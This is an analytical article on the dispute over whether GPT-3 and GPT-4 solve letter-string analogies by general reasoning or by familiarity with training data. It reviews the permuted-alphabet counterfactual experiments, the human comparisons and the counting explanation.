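# Hodel and West's Counterfactual-Alphabet Challenge to Analogical Reasoning in GPT-3

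## Letter-string analogies and the claim that GPT-3 reasons by analogy

Analogical reasoning is the ability to solve an unfamiliar problem by comparing its structure with that of a more familiar one. Psychologists treat it as a core part of human intelligence and use analogy tests to measure how well people cope with new problems. In July 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), reported the same ability in GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had trained to predict how a text continues. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, they compared the model with students on four kinds of analogy test, and GPT-3 matched or beat the students on most of them. They claimed that it did so zero-shot, meaning without training on that kind of problem and without worked examples in the prompt.

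In *Response*, Damian Hodel and Jevin West (2023) of the University of Washington objected that nobody had ruled out the presence of such puzzles in GPT-3's training data or shown that a test designed for people measures the same thing in a language model. They also altered one of the four tests, the letter-string analogies, and GPT-3 failed most of the altered problems. The first version of *Response* appeared on 30 August 2023, a month after the original study. The UCLA group replied in April 2024 with *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, in which Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) attributed the failures largely to the models' trouble with counting. Webb (2025) then made the same argument in the journal PNAS Nexus.

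Both sides accept the original scores but disagree about whether they came from a general procedure for finding a relation and applying it elsewhere, or from familiarity with a well-known kind of puzzle.

### The letter-string domain

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, invented letter-string analogies in the early 1980s. He and Melanie Mitchell, then his student, used them in Copycat, a computer program they built to model how people make analogies. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must change ijk "in the same way". Almost everyone answers ijl, according to Hofstadter and Mitchell's book chapter *The Copycat Project* (1995). People notice that the rightmost letter was replaced by the next letter in the alphabet, and they make the same change to ijk.

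Letter-string problems were meant for studying analogy in general. Hofstadter (1984), in *The Copycat Project*, an MIT memo, called the domain an "ideal gas" of analogy, meaning a setting that never arises in real life but shows the main properties of analogies in a small, uncontaminated form. The successor relation stands for any relation between two different things, such as "parent of" or "neighbour of". A run such as abc stands for any group held together by that kind of relation, such as a family or a neighbourhood. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describes each string as an idealised situation, with objects, relations among them and an event that changes one of them.

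To keep the domain general, Hofstadter and Mitchell excluded most of what people know about letters, including their shapes, their sounds and the words they might spell, and they excluded arithmetic too. A puzzle may rely on the fact that u comes right after t, but not on the fact that t comes eleven letters after i, because people rarely use facts of that sort when they make analogies. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) returned to this restriction during the dispute over GPT-3 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explaining that Hofstadter and Mitchell wanted to study general mechanisms, not skill in counting letter positions.

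These puzzles have favoured answers but no single correct one. Someone could answer the ijk puzzle with ijd, on the rule "replace the last letter by d", or with ijk, on the rule "replace every c by d". Both rules fit the example. People seldom offer such answers, and even those who do find them less convincing than ijl. Other puzzles divide people more. Suppose aabc changes to aabd, and the new string is ijkk. The literal rule gives ijkl, which most people find crude because it breaks up the pair of k's. Many prefer ijll, which treats the pair as one unit. A few notice that the doubled letters sit at opposite ends of the two strings, read the second string backwards, and answer hjkk. Hofstadter and Mitchell use the term "slippage" for such shifts, in which the new string leads people to replace one concept with a related one, such as "letter" with "group of letters" or "successor" with "predecessor".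 Hofstadter argued that no fixed rule, however elaborate, could pick out the good answers in every case.

Every percentage given for "accuracy" on letter strings in the later dispute measures agreement with the answer the experimenters expected. Hodel and West credit Mitchell with pointing this out, and they kept the word "accuracy" only so that their figures would be comparable with the original ones. This matters little for the simplest puzzles, where nearly everyone gives the same answer, and more as the puzzles get harder.

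Mitchell tested GPT-3 on letter strings well before the UCLA study. In her August 2020 essay *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?*, she found that the model did abysmally until she put spaces between the letters, and that even then it needed at least one solved example. With three examples, it could extend the pattern to longer strings. She doubted that success after examples counted as analogy, since a model might copy the pattern of the earlier answers and ignore the rest of the prompt.

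### What Webb, Holyoak and Lu did and found

By the time of the UCLA study, OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, a newer variant trained further on human feedback about its answers. Webb and colleagues tested this variant on a new set of letter-string problems they wrote. Each problem shows a source string before and after a change, then a target string to change in the same way. They used six types of change.

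| Transformation | Source | Target | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | i j k l | i j k l m |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l | i j k m |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e | i j k l | h j k l |
| Remove redundant letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e | i j k k l m | i j k l m |
| Fix alphabetic sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e | i j k x m | i j k l m |
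| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | k j i l m | i j k l m |

All the problems in the table are zero-generalization problems, in which source and target differ only in the letters used. Webb and colleagues made harder ones by changing the form of the target as well. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, the solver has to treat each pair in i i j j k k l l as a single item and answer i i j j k k m m. Other generalizations replaced letters with numbers, doubled the length of the target, reversed its order, put an x between its letters, or spaced the letters two places apart, as in i k m o. The hardest problems combined three generalizations. The original study therefore already included an interval size of two, though only in the target.

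Fifty-seven UCLA undergraduates each solved 28 problems, typing free-response answers. They first saw one example, a a a changing to b b b, which used none of the six transformations. GPT-3 received 300 problems at each level of difficulty, from zero to three generalizations. Its prompt began with "Let's try to complete the pattern:", put each string in square brackets, and ended with an open bracket, after which the model filled in its answer.

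GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were about three quarters higher than the students' (odds ratio 1.76, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.31). Most of this lead came from the zero-generalization problems. Each added generalization cut GPT-3's odds of success roughly in half (odds ratio 0.51) and the students' by about a third (0.66).

The problems that were hard for the students were also mostly hard for GPT-3, whose accuracy correlated with theirs at r = 0.7 across 41 problem subtypes. Webb and colleagues took this as a sign of human-like processing. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because two quite different methods can fail on the same complications. Webb and colleagues also left open the possibility that GPT-3 works in a way "fundamentally different from the human variety".

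Another set of problems asked GPT-3 to apply changes in letter strings to series of words. For example, if a b c becomes a b d, then "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". Other series ran from love to hate, from penny to quarter and from second to day. GPT-3 did well on these problems, though its performance varied across transformations, and the authors inferred that it had an abstract notion of succession that was not tied to the alphabet. This result counts against the view that the model merely knew the alphabet, although all the word series are familiar too.

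Webb and colleagues' best answer to the charge of memorisation comes from a different task, the Digit Matrices. These are text puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test in which the solver completes a grid of shapes. Each cell of a 3-by-3 grid holds one or more digits, except the last, which the solver must fill. In a simple case, the rows are 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a gap, and the answer is 9. Harder problems apply several rules at once in different positions within the cell, or require the solver to combine sets of digits by logical rules such as "everything that appears in either of the other two columns". Webb and colleagues invented the format for the study, so they said they could be sure that GPT-3 had never encountered problems of this type. The model beat the average of 40 students both when it wrote the answer itself (odds ratio 1.88)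 and when it chose among eight options (odds ratio 6.27), though the best student got everything right.

Because the format was new, GPT-3 could not have recalled these particular puzzles. It is less clear whether their parts were new, since runs of digits that go up by one or two are common in any large body of text. Hodel and West report that Mitchell denied that the puzzles are equivalent to Raven's in complexity and difficulty. Webb and colleagues, however, found that people made errors at very similar rates on the two tests, though the digit version does not require the solver to pick out shapes from an image.

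Results in the remaining two domains were more mixed. On verbal analogies of the form "love is to hate as rich is to what?", GPT-3 equalled or beat people on three of four existing problem sets and scored slightly lower on the other. The story task was to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third, where only one shared the third story's pattern of cause and effect. On this task, 54 students clearly outperformed GPT-3 (odds ratio 0.37). When the matching story had different characters and a different setting (a "far" analogy), GPT-3's choices did not differ significantly from chance. GPT-4, the successor model, did better in an early trial.

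The authors listed other limits as well:

- GPT-3 could use a story about an army that splits up to attack a fortress to solve a medical problem about converging rays, but it failed at a children's task of moving gumballs between bowls with simple tools. It could name the parallels between that task and a helpful story, yet it proposed mechanically nonsensical solutions, which the authors blamed on a lack of physical reasoning.
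- Its letter-string scores fell when the opening line was missing or when the problem took the form of an ordinary sentence. Even then they stayed within one standard deviation of the human average.
- It had no lasting memory for past episodes, and so could not search its own experience for a useful comparison as people do.

Despite these caveats, they concluded that GPT-3 has "a very general capacity to identify and generalize—in zero-shot fashion—relational patterns" in both formal problems and meaningful texts. Hodel and West later attacked two parts of this claim, "very general" and "zero-shot".

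In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the tests on Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights are public. They confirmed the direction and significance of the effects for the Digit Matrices and the stories. Mixtral did not surpass people on letter strings, however, so GPT-3's lead on that test may have depended partly on the particular model.

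### Counterfactual tasks

A high score on a familiar kind of problem does not by itself show whether a model is reasoning or recalling. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, proposed a way to distinguish the two. They describe a task as a function that turns an input into an output under certain background conditions, such as the base 10 that most text about arithmetic assumes. A counterfactual task keeps the input and the reasoning procedure but changes one of those conditions to something rarer.

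Their standard example is addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries over when it reaches nine. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, 7 and 5 make one nine and three, so one writes 3 and carries 1, and the answer is 63. Anyone who understands carrying can do both sums, but someone who has only memorised the answers will keep saying 62. The inference is that a solver using a general procedure should do almost as well in base 9 as in base 10, unlike one relying on memorised answers.

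A model might also fail because it did not understand the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added comprehension checks, which are simpler questions whose answers differ between the ordinary and changed conditions. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 8, for example, is 10. A model that passes this check but still fails the sums has understood the instruction but cannot do the sums in base 9.

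The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 100 percent of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 23.4 percent in base 9. When prompted to think step by step, it got 98.2 and 38.6 percent right. It passed the comprehension check for base 9 in 90 percent of cases, so misunderstanding the instruction explains only a small part of the drop. Wu and colleagues found declines, most of them smaller, across 11 tasks that included programming, chess and spatial reasoning.

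The inference holds only if the changed task is about as hard as the original. Wu and colleagues concede that this is difficult to guarantee and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Their example is a question about the notes of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician may recall the tune in its usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. A drop in the score could then reflect the extra step rather than a lack of general skill, although they add that needing the extra step may itself be a sign that the musician relies on the usual key.

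Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can both reason and recite, in varying proportions. GPT-4 did much better in base 8 (82.3 percent) than in base 9, probably because base 8 is more common in text, which suggests it relied on memory. But 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its base-9 accuracy to 88.4 percent, and models that did well on the ordinary tasks tended to do well on the changed ones, which suggests some skill that transfers. For letter strings, the equivalent test changes the order of the alphabet.

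## Hodel and West's objection and their experiments

Hodel and West supported their two objections, about training data and human tests, with argument rather than experiments. They then altered the puzzles to see whether GPT-3's success depended on familiar material.

### Had GPT-3 seen such puzzles before?

The complaint about training data turns on the meaning of "zero-shot", and it has three premises:

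1. A model solves a problem zero-shot only if its training contained no problems of that kind.
2. GPT-3 learned from a vast amount of web text, and people have been writing about letter-string puzzles since the 1980s.
3. Webb, Holyoak and Lu did not rule out that this text included such puzzles, and they admitted that it might.

Hodel and West conclude that the study did not establish that GPT-3 can do zero-shot reasoning on letter strings. They regard the claim that it can as extraordinary, so they put the burden of proof on the people who make it.

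Hodel and West took the admission from the study's peer-review file, though it also appears in the supplement. In the supplement, Webb and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 may have trained on other letter-string problems, since several web pages discuss them. But they say that GPT-3 could not have memorised the problems in the study, because they wrote that set themselves. They also found no sign that GPT-3 knew such puzzles when they asked it to describe them or give examples.

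Neither reassurance is strong. The easiest successor problem in their set, in which a b c d becomes a b c e, is Hofstadter's classic puzzle with one more letter, so the items were new versions of an existing kind of problem. A model may also be able to continue a pattern it cannot describe on request. Hodel and West tried a similar probe on ChatGPT, asking it for an example of a "copycat problem", and printed the reply. But the study tested a different model, so ChatGPT's reply is only indirect evidence about GPT-3.

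The supplement has better evidence about where the skill came from. Webb and colleagues compared four variants of GPT-3, including code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further on public computer code. This variant did well on letter strings and the Digit Matrices but scored near chance on verbal analogies. Webb and colleagues think its success probably came from the code, which has a similarly regular structure. This explanation also relies on training data, but it differs from Hodel and West's. A model that applies what it learned about ordered sequences from code to letter puzzles has carried a skill over to a new kind of problem, which a model that has read many letter puzzles may not have done.

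In their April 2024 reply, Webb and colleagues object that Hodel and West overlook how much of the material was new. Their main example is the Digit Matrices, but they also cite their letter-string variants, especially the one in which a change to p q r has to carry over to "cold cool warm". They find it implausible that these materials, or anything very similar, were on the internet before the study. In the 2025 version of the reply, they call the view they oppose "approximate retrieval", meaning imitation of similar material in the training data, which is a broader charge than word-for-word memorisation and harder to refute.

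The reply weakens the sweeping claim that GPT-3 can solve only puzzles it has read, because GPT-3 beat the student average on the Digit Matrices. It gives less support to the results on ordinary letter strings, which the admission was about. Webb and colleagues also exaggerate when they call the Digit Matrices "counterfactual reorderings" of the digits 1 to 9. Some of the matrices show digits out of their usual order, but none requires the solver to count in a new order. When a row rises by two, 7 still comes after 5, whereas a permuted alphabet requires the solver to set the usual order aside.

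### Does a human test measure the same thing in a model?

Hodel and West also argue that when a language model matches people's scores on an analogy test, this does not show equal ability unless someone checks that the test works for models as it does for people. This objection would apply even if every puzzle had been new to GPT-3. Psychologists trust analogy tests because people's scores on one such test correlate with their scores on others. A language model learns differently and may reach the same answers in a different way.

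The original study does rely on this step. Webb and colleagues treat success on the Digit Matrices as evidence that GPT-3 has the core capabilities behind analogy because people's scores on verbal, visual and mathematical analogies are highly correlated. But there is reason to doubt that the correlation holds for models. In the study's own supplement, the code-trained variant did well on matrices and letter strings but scored close to chance on verbal analogies, which would be surprising in a person.

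Other researchers had similar doubts at the time. Heaven (2023) interviewed several of them for *Large language models aren't people*, an MIT Technology Review article published on the same day as the first version of Hodel and West's paper. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind told him that psychological tests for humans rest on many assumptions that may not hold for language models. Mitchell said that a test result does not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person, though she also called the UCLA work "a well-done study". Webb agreed that these were difficult questions. He said that many published exams were almost certainly in the models' training data and that "we really can't conclude much of anything" from those exams, but that he had built the matrices from scratch to avoid this problem.

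Heaven also describes an earlier use of the method Hodel and West used. GPT-3 had passed a test of whether it could track a character's false belief. In the story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the character has not looked inside. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, made the bag transparent so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3 then got her belief wrong.

The complaint about human tests also creates a difficulty for this method. If a high score on a human test does not show that a model can reason, a low score on an altered version does not by itself show that it can't. Hodel and West need some reason to think their altered puzzles are a fair test of GPT-3 in particular.

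### The altered puzzles

Hodel and West raised the interval size in the zero-generalization problems from one to two, and in some of these problems they also replaced the ordinary alphabet with a permuted one.

The first half of the new order is x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and the second half is a h v g m u o p d i c s e.

Suppose x y l k becomes x y l b, and the solver has to change t n j r in the same way. Only the last letter changes, from k to b. In the new alphabet, the letters after k are w and then b, so the last letter moves forward two places. The letters after r are q and then a, so the answer is t n j a. Someone who ignored the new alphabet would see no sensible relation between k and b, and might use the literal rule "replace the last letter with b", which gives t n j b.

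Webb and colleagues, who reused the problems for their reply, explain that the larger interval worked differently depending on the type of problem. In the extend, successor and predecessor problems, only the letter that changes moves two places. In the other three types, neighbouring letters in the string are all two places apart. The examples below follow these rules.

| Transformation | Source | Target | Expected answer |
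|---|---|---|---|
| Extend sequence | x y l k → x y l k b | t n j r | t n j r a |
| Successor | x y l k → x y l b | t n j r | t n j a |
| Predecessor | l k w b → x k w b | j r q a | t r q a |
| Remove redundant letter | x l l w f t → x l w f t | n r a a v m | n r a v m |
| Fix sequence | x l w e t → x l w f t | n r p v m | n r a v m |
| Sort | x f w l t → x l w f t | n r m v a | n r a v m |

GPT-3 received 50 problems of each type, with and without the permuted alphabet. Hodel and West set its temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely continuation at each step and removes most of the randomness from its answers. For the permuted alphabet, they told GPT-3 to "use this fictional alphabet", listed the letters in order, and then gave the original study's opening line and the puzzle. Bad wording is unlikely to explain the results, because Lewis and Mitchell later tried three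 prompts for *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and Hodel and West's gave the best scores for every model.

### What GPT-3 got right and wrong

With the permuted alphabet and an interval of two, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 0.1 on four of the six problem types: extend, successor, predecessor and fix. Each type had only fifty problems, so a measured score of 0.3 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 0.45, but the drops in accuracy were much too large to be due to chance.

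On the other two types, "remove" and "sort", GPT-3 still performed near its original level. Hodel and West's explanation is that these are the only types in which GPT-3 does not have to find a new letter in the alphabet. It only has to delete a duplicate or rearrange the given letters. They also take the two results as a sign that GPT-3 could process the new alphabet, so it did not fail on the other types because it misunderstood the instructions.

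The "remove" problems can't support that last inference, because a solver can delete the second a from n r a a v m without knowing any alphabet. The "sort" problems are better evidence, because the correct order of n, r, m, v and a depends on the new alphabet. A solver also couldn't reliably copy the swap from the source, since the original design chose the swapped positions separately for source and target. If GPT-3 sorted these strings about as well as ordinary ones, it must have been using the listed order at least some of the time. Its difficulty would then be in finding the letter a certain number of places along, which fits the counting explanation that Webb and colleagues later gave. However, Hodel and West report this result inconsistently. Their discussion groups "sort" with "remove", but one caption names "remove" as the only type on which accuracy did not decline significantly.

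### From "may reside" to "resides"

The first version of the paper, in August 2023, had no data from people, so it was unclear whether students would also fail the altered puzzles that GPT-3 had failed. Webb predicted that people would struggle too. Hodel and West wrote that the answer "may reside" in the training data.

In the May 2024 second version, Hodel and West added results from 121 University of Washington undergraduates, who each solved one randomly chosen problem of each subtype. The students did slightly better on the original problems than the UCLA students had. Their accuracy was about as high on the altered problems, with or without the permuted alphabet, and well above GPT-3's. This result is the most important addition and goes against Webb's prediction, although people in Webb and colleagues' own sample did worse at an interval of two than at one.

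Hodel and West also added comprehension checks. They now wrote that their results suggest the answer "resides" in the training data, and they rejected the idea that GPT-3 had developed mechanisms like those behind human intelligence. The original study had raised that idea only as one possibility, and had also raised the possibility that GPT-3 works quite differently from people.

The new evidence does not justify so much extra confidence. The students' scores show that the altered puzzles are not too hard for people, but not why GPT-3 did poorly on them, and Hodel and West had not searched its training data for the puzzles it got right. GPT-3 may have failed because the material was unfamiliar, but to prefer that explanation, Hodel and West would have to rule out others, such as difficulty with the instructions or with an extra step that the changes introduced.

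### An unfamiliar alphabet is not the only cause

Hodel and West's own results on the ordinary alphabet complicate their explanation. With an interval of two, a b c d becomes a b c f, so i j k l should become i j k n. At this interval, GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 0.3 on the extend problems and below 0.2 on the predecessor problems, even though the alphabet was as familiar to it as any sequence. GPT-3 also did badly at an interval of five, where i j k l should become i j k q.

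The comprehension checks test the missing combination, a permuted alphabet with an interval of one. Hodel and West use them to check understanding, but they are also the cleanest test of how the permuted alphabet alone affects performance.

| | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet | Original level | About 0.3 on extend, below 0.2 on predecessor |
| Permuted alphabet | At least 30 percent of original level, except on predecessor | Below 0.1 on four of six types |

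Each change lowered GPT-3's scores, and the two together reduced them almost to zero on four problem types. The training-data explanation can account for this, because puzzles that skip a letter are probably rare on the web even in the ordinary alphabet, and a model that relied on remembered puzzles would fail them too. But a larger interval also makes the puzzles harder, because the solver has to notice the size of the jump and then move that many places. The results can't separate the effect of rarity from that of added difficulty. At an interval of five, the puzzles also begin to depend on facts about distances in the alphabet, which Hofstadter and Mitchell had wanted to keep out of the domain.

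The extend problems are also odd. In the original study's version of the larger interval, a target such as i k m o shows the spacing three times before the solver has to continue it. In Hodel and West's version, a b c d becomes a b c d f. The letters advance in single steps until one jump at the end, so the solver has only one example from which to infer the rule, and the result no longer looks like an extended sequence. A solver who answered i j k l m would continue the alphabet correctly but be marked wrong. The students evidently coped with such problems, but GPT-3's low score on them is weak evidence that it had memorised the ordinary ones.

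### How good were the comprehension checks?

Hodel and West used two checks, and neither fits the design that Wu and colleagues had proposed. The first kept the permuted alphabet but returned the interval to one. Its correct answers depend on the new alphabet, as they should, but it is a full analogy problem and not a simpler question, so a low score could mean either that GPT-3 misunderstood the alphabet or that it failed at the analogy. The second changed the prompt but left the letter strings unchanged. It is a useful control for wording and shows that the new prompt alone lowered GPT-3's accuracy somewhat, but it can't show that GPT-3 understood a different alphabet.

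The standard for passing was also low. Hodel and West accepted that GPT-3 could process the changes because it kept at least 30 percent of its original accuracy on everything except the predecessor problems in the permuted alphabet. By that standard, a model whose accuracy fell from 90 percent to 27 percent would pass. GPT-4 had done far better on the base-9 check.

Their account of the results is also hard to follow. In the text, they name predecessor as the only type below 30 percent, but in the caption to the same results, they report accuracy above 0.2 on everything except "remove" and "sort" in the permuted alphabet. Yet GPT-3 supposedly did nearly as well as before on those two types in the same alphabet with the larger interval, and it would be strange for it to do worse on the easier version.

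A simpler check by Lewis and Mitchell supports Hodel and West more strongly than their own check does. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-3 for the next letter in a permuted alphabet. It was right 82 percent of the time for letters affected by the reordering, so it could usually follow the new order, at least one step at a time.

### The comparison with people

Hodel and West deny that comparing GPT-3 with people counts as evidence, because a test for humans may not be valid for a model. Yet their main conclusion depends on comparing students, who coped with the altered puzzles, with GPT-3, which did not.

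In their defense, Hodel and West could be using the students' scores only to show that the altered puzzles are still solvable and not much harder than the originals, not to measure GPT-3's ability. A counterfactual test needs some control of this kind. But the control works only if what is easy for people is also easy for a language model that reasons by analogy, and Hodel and West's complaint about human tests gives a reason to doubt this. For example, a student can look back at the printed alphabet and count along it, whereas GPT-3 had to write its answer at once, with no room for working. The complaint about human tests and the reliance on students' scores therefore weaken each other.

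The experiments also cover only a small part of what the original study claimed. Hodel and West altered only the zero-generalization letter-string problems. They did not test the Digit Matrices, the verbal analogies or the stories, although later researchers did alter the matrices. Their results are good evidence that GPT-3's skill with letter strings was brittle, and against the claim of a "very general capacity". But Hodel and West also conclude that GPT-3 does well only on simple analogies in the standard English alphabet, and its scores on the Digit Matrices, which contain no letters, contradict that.

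## Is the failure one of analogy or of counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu accept that GPT models do badly with a permuted alphabet, but they deny that this shows an inability to reason by analogy. In their April 2024 preprint, they argue that the altered puzzles also require counting. To see how two strings differ, the solver has to work out where their letters fall in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to have trouble counting the items in a list. A model could therefore be good at analogies and still fail because it gets the letters' positions wrong.

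Psychologists call an extra skill of this kind an auxiliary task demand. A child who cannot read yet will fail a written analogy test however well she understands analogies, so a fair tester reads the questions aloud. Webb and colleagues want language models to be tested with the same care. They see no reason to expect that counting and analogy, which may develop together in people, will also do so in a system with such different origins.

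The counting explanation needs evidence, because a defender could blame almost any failure on the lack of some other skill. Webb and colleagues tested this explanation by giving GPT-4 a more reliable way to count.

### GPT-4 with code execution

They gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one puzzle, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a few lines of Python that stored the permuted alphabet as a list and looked up each letter's position. Python counts from zero, so v was at position 15 and m at position 17, while the other three letters stayed the same. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves forward two places. It then wrote more code, which found f at position 6, moved to position 8 and returned t. Its answer, k w b t, was correct.

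The prompt contained only the alphabet and the puzzle, with no instruction to use code and no hint that positions mattered, so GPT-4 produced the plan itself.

The journal version, published in May 2025, has the fullest results. Without code, Webb and colleagues report, GPT-4 solved 21.7 percent of the puzzles. With code, they found no significant difference between its accuracy and that of people (P = 0.92). They also ran three further tests:

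- They told the code-running model not to use code, in case it had some other advantage, such as hidden instructions from OpenAI. Its accuracy was 22.5 percent, about the same as ordinary GPT-4's.
- They let GPT-4 reason step by step without code. This helped (P = 0.004), but GPT-4 still did worse than people and worse than it did with code.
- They asked GPT-4 for the distance between two letters in the permuted alphabet, using distances of no more than two places in either direction. It was right 10.8 percent of the time. Someone who knew that range and guessed at random would have done better.

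These results are strong evidence that running code caused the improvement, but weaker evidence that counting was the only obstacle, because code does more than count. In the k w b f puzzle, it also applied the rule and put the answer together.

GPT-4 might also have seen the puzzles in training. Hodel and West had put their problems online in 2023, and the training data for this version of GPT-4 ran to December of that year. In the preprint, Webb and colleagues checked for this by making new puzzles from a second permuted alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did about as well on them as on the old ones (P = 0.52). They also tested an older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended in April 2023, and its scores without code were similar to the newer version's (P = 0.12). The second alphabet is the more useful check because it tested GPT-4 with code, and the success with code was the result that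 needed explaining.

GPT-4's explanations also count in Webb's favour. According to the preprint, GPT-4 explained the rule accurately every time it answered correctly. A correct answer alone would be weaker evidence, because a model can reach it using the wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that on a different, grid-based test of abstract reasoning, about 27 percent of the correct outputs of o3, a later OpenAI model, rested on wrong or unintended rules, compared with about 7 percent for people.

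### Which puzzles GPT-4 still missed

The preprint also lists the errors GPT-4 made when running code, grouped by problem type. The researchers gave it only ten problems of each type at each interval size, 120 in all, because they had to grade its long answers by hand.

| Transformation | Missed at interval one (of 10) | Missed at interval two (of 10) | Errors that fit another valid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
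| Extend sequence | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Successor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predecessor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Remove redundant letter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fix sequence | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Sort | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 23 |

GPT-4 therefore missed 50 of the 120 problems, which puts its accuracy at about 58 percent, give or take nine points for sampling error. (The journal version gives a lower share of errors that fit another valid rule, 38 percent against the preprint's 46, so this table may not match the results behind the journal's figures.)

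The average combines near-complete success on some problem types with near-complete failure on others. With code, GPT-4 solved 19 of the 20 successor problems and 16 of the 20 predecessor problems. The counting explanation fits these cases best, because they require finding a letter a given number of places away, and GPT-4 usually found it once it could look up positions.

GPT-4 solved all ten extend problems with an interval of one, but only one of ten with an interval of two. Webb and colleagues found that it had used code to measure the jump in the source string only in the one success. In the nine failures, it had wrongly assumed a jump of one place. They take this as further evidence that counting limits GPT-4. But GPT-4 had the means to count in those nine cases and didn't use them, apparently because it treated the string as an ordinary run of neighbouring letters. Noticing that the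 last step is different is part of finding the relation, so this looks at least as much like a failure of analogy as one of counting.

The fix problems are even harder to explain by counting. Suppose x l w e t becomes x l w f t, and the solver has to change n r p v m in the same way. Written as alphabet positions, the first change is from 0 2 4 25 8 to 0 2 4 6 8, and the new string is 9 11 20 15 17. No counting remains once the letters are numbers, and it is fairly easy to see that the 20 should be 13. Yet GPT-4 with code missed all 20 problems of this type.

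Webb and colleagues point out that many of these errors followed a different but valid rule. In one sort problem, the source x k l y w becomes x y l k w, which puts the letters in the permuted order. For the target h r q a j, the expected answer is j r q a h, but a solver could also read the change as "swap the second and fourth letters" and answer h a q r j. People make errors of this kind too. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that about 39 percent of a sample of people's errors fitted an alternative rule.

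That makes GPT-4's errors more human-like, but it doesn't make them counting errors. A solver who swaps the second and fourth letters has chosen a more literal relation than the one most people prefer, and letter-string puzzles were meant to test how solvers choose between relations.

### Why the two groups of people differed

GPT-4 with code matched people partly because the people in this study found the puzzles hard. If they scored roughly 58 percent, they missed many of them. They also did much worse at an interval of two than at one (P = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹). By contrast, the students in Hodel and West's study did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals, though the two studies differed in several ways.

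| | Webb and colleagues | Hodel and West |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 99 people at interval one and 97 others at interval two, recruited online | 121 undergraduates at one university |
| Reward | $3 | Course credit |
| Problems per person | 6 | 18 |
| Ordinary alphabet | Not tested | Intervals of one and two |
| Permuted alphabet | Intervals of one and two | Interval of two only |
| Example with the permuted alphabet | No | Yes |

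Neither study tested all four combinations of alphabet and interval, but the difference in design does not resolve the conflict between their results. Both sets of results could hold for the same people only if an interval of one were much easier in the permuted alphabet than in the ordinary one, which is hard to believe.

Practice may explain some of the gap. Hodel and West showed their students an extra example that introduced the permuted alphabet, and each student solved three problems of every type, whereas Webb's participants solved only one of each. The students may also have been better at puzzles than Webb's participants, who signed up online. We can't tell from either study which of these mattered, but whether GPT-4 with code is level with people depends on which people it is compared with. It might well have fallen short of Hodel and West's students.

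### Lewis and Mitchell's rejoinder

Lewis and Mitchell, whose work the preprint had also criticised, replied later in 2024 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A journal published their paper in February 2025 as *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*.

Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require anyone to turn letters into positions. In one of their examples, which uses Hodel and West's alphabet, b f z t becomes b f z n, and the solver has to change p d i c in the same way. The solver only has to see that n comes right after t, find the letter that comes right after c, and answer p d i s, without needing to know that p is the 21st letter. Solvers need the concepts "next" and "previous", and Lewis and Mitchell wanted to find out whether the models could apply them to a new order.

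They are right about an interval of one, which their simplest problems used. At an interval of two, the solver has to take the next letter twice, which requires counting, though only to two.

Lewis and Mitchell also object that arithmetic violates the spirit of the domain, since Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept it out. This is a good reason not to treat the code-running model's method as the kind of analogy-making the puzzles were built to study, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 fails without code.

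Lewis and Mitchell's strongest evidence comes from comprehension checks, in which they asked each model for the letter after or before a given one in a permuted alphabet. On questions that involved at least one moved letter, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time and the previous letter 93 to 100 percent of the time, depending on how many letters had moved. GPT-3.5 was less reliable, and named the previous letter correctly only 49 percent of the time when two letters had changed places.

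GPT-4 also answered every check question on symbol alphabets correctly. Those checks tested the successor and predecessor relations. The simplest analogies in the same alphabets used only those two relations, yet GPT-4 did far worse on them than people did. Trouble with counting is therefore not an obvious reason for it to fail a puzzle that requires naming the next symbol.

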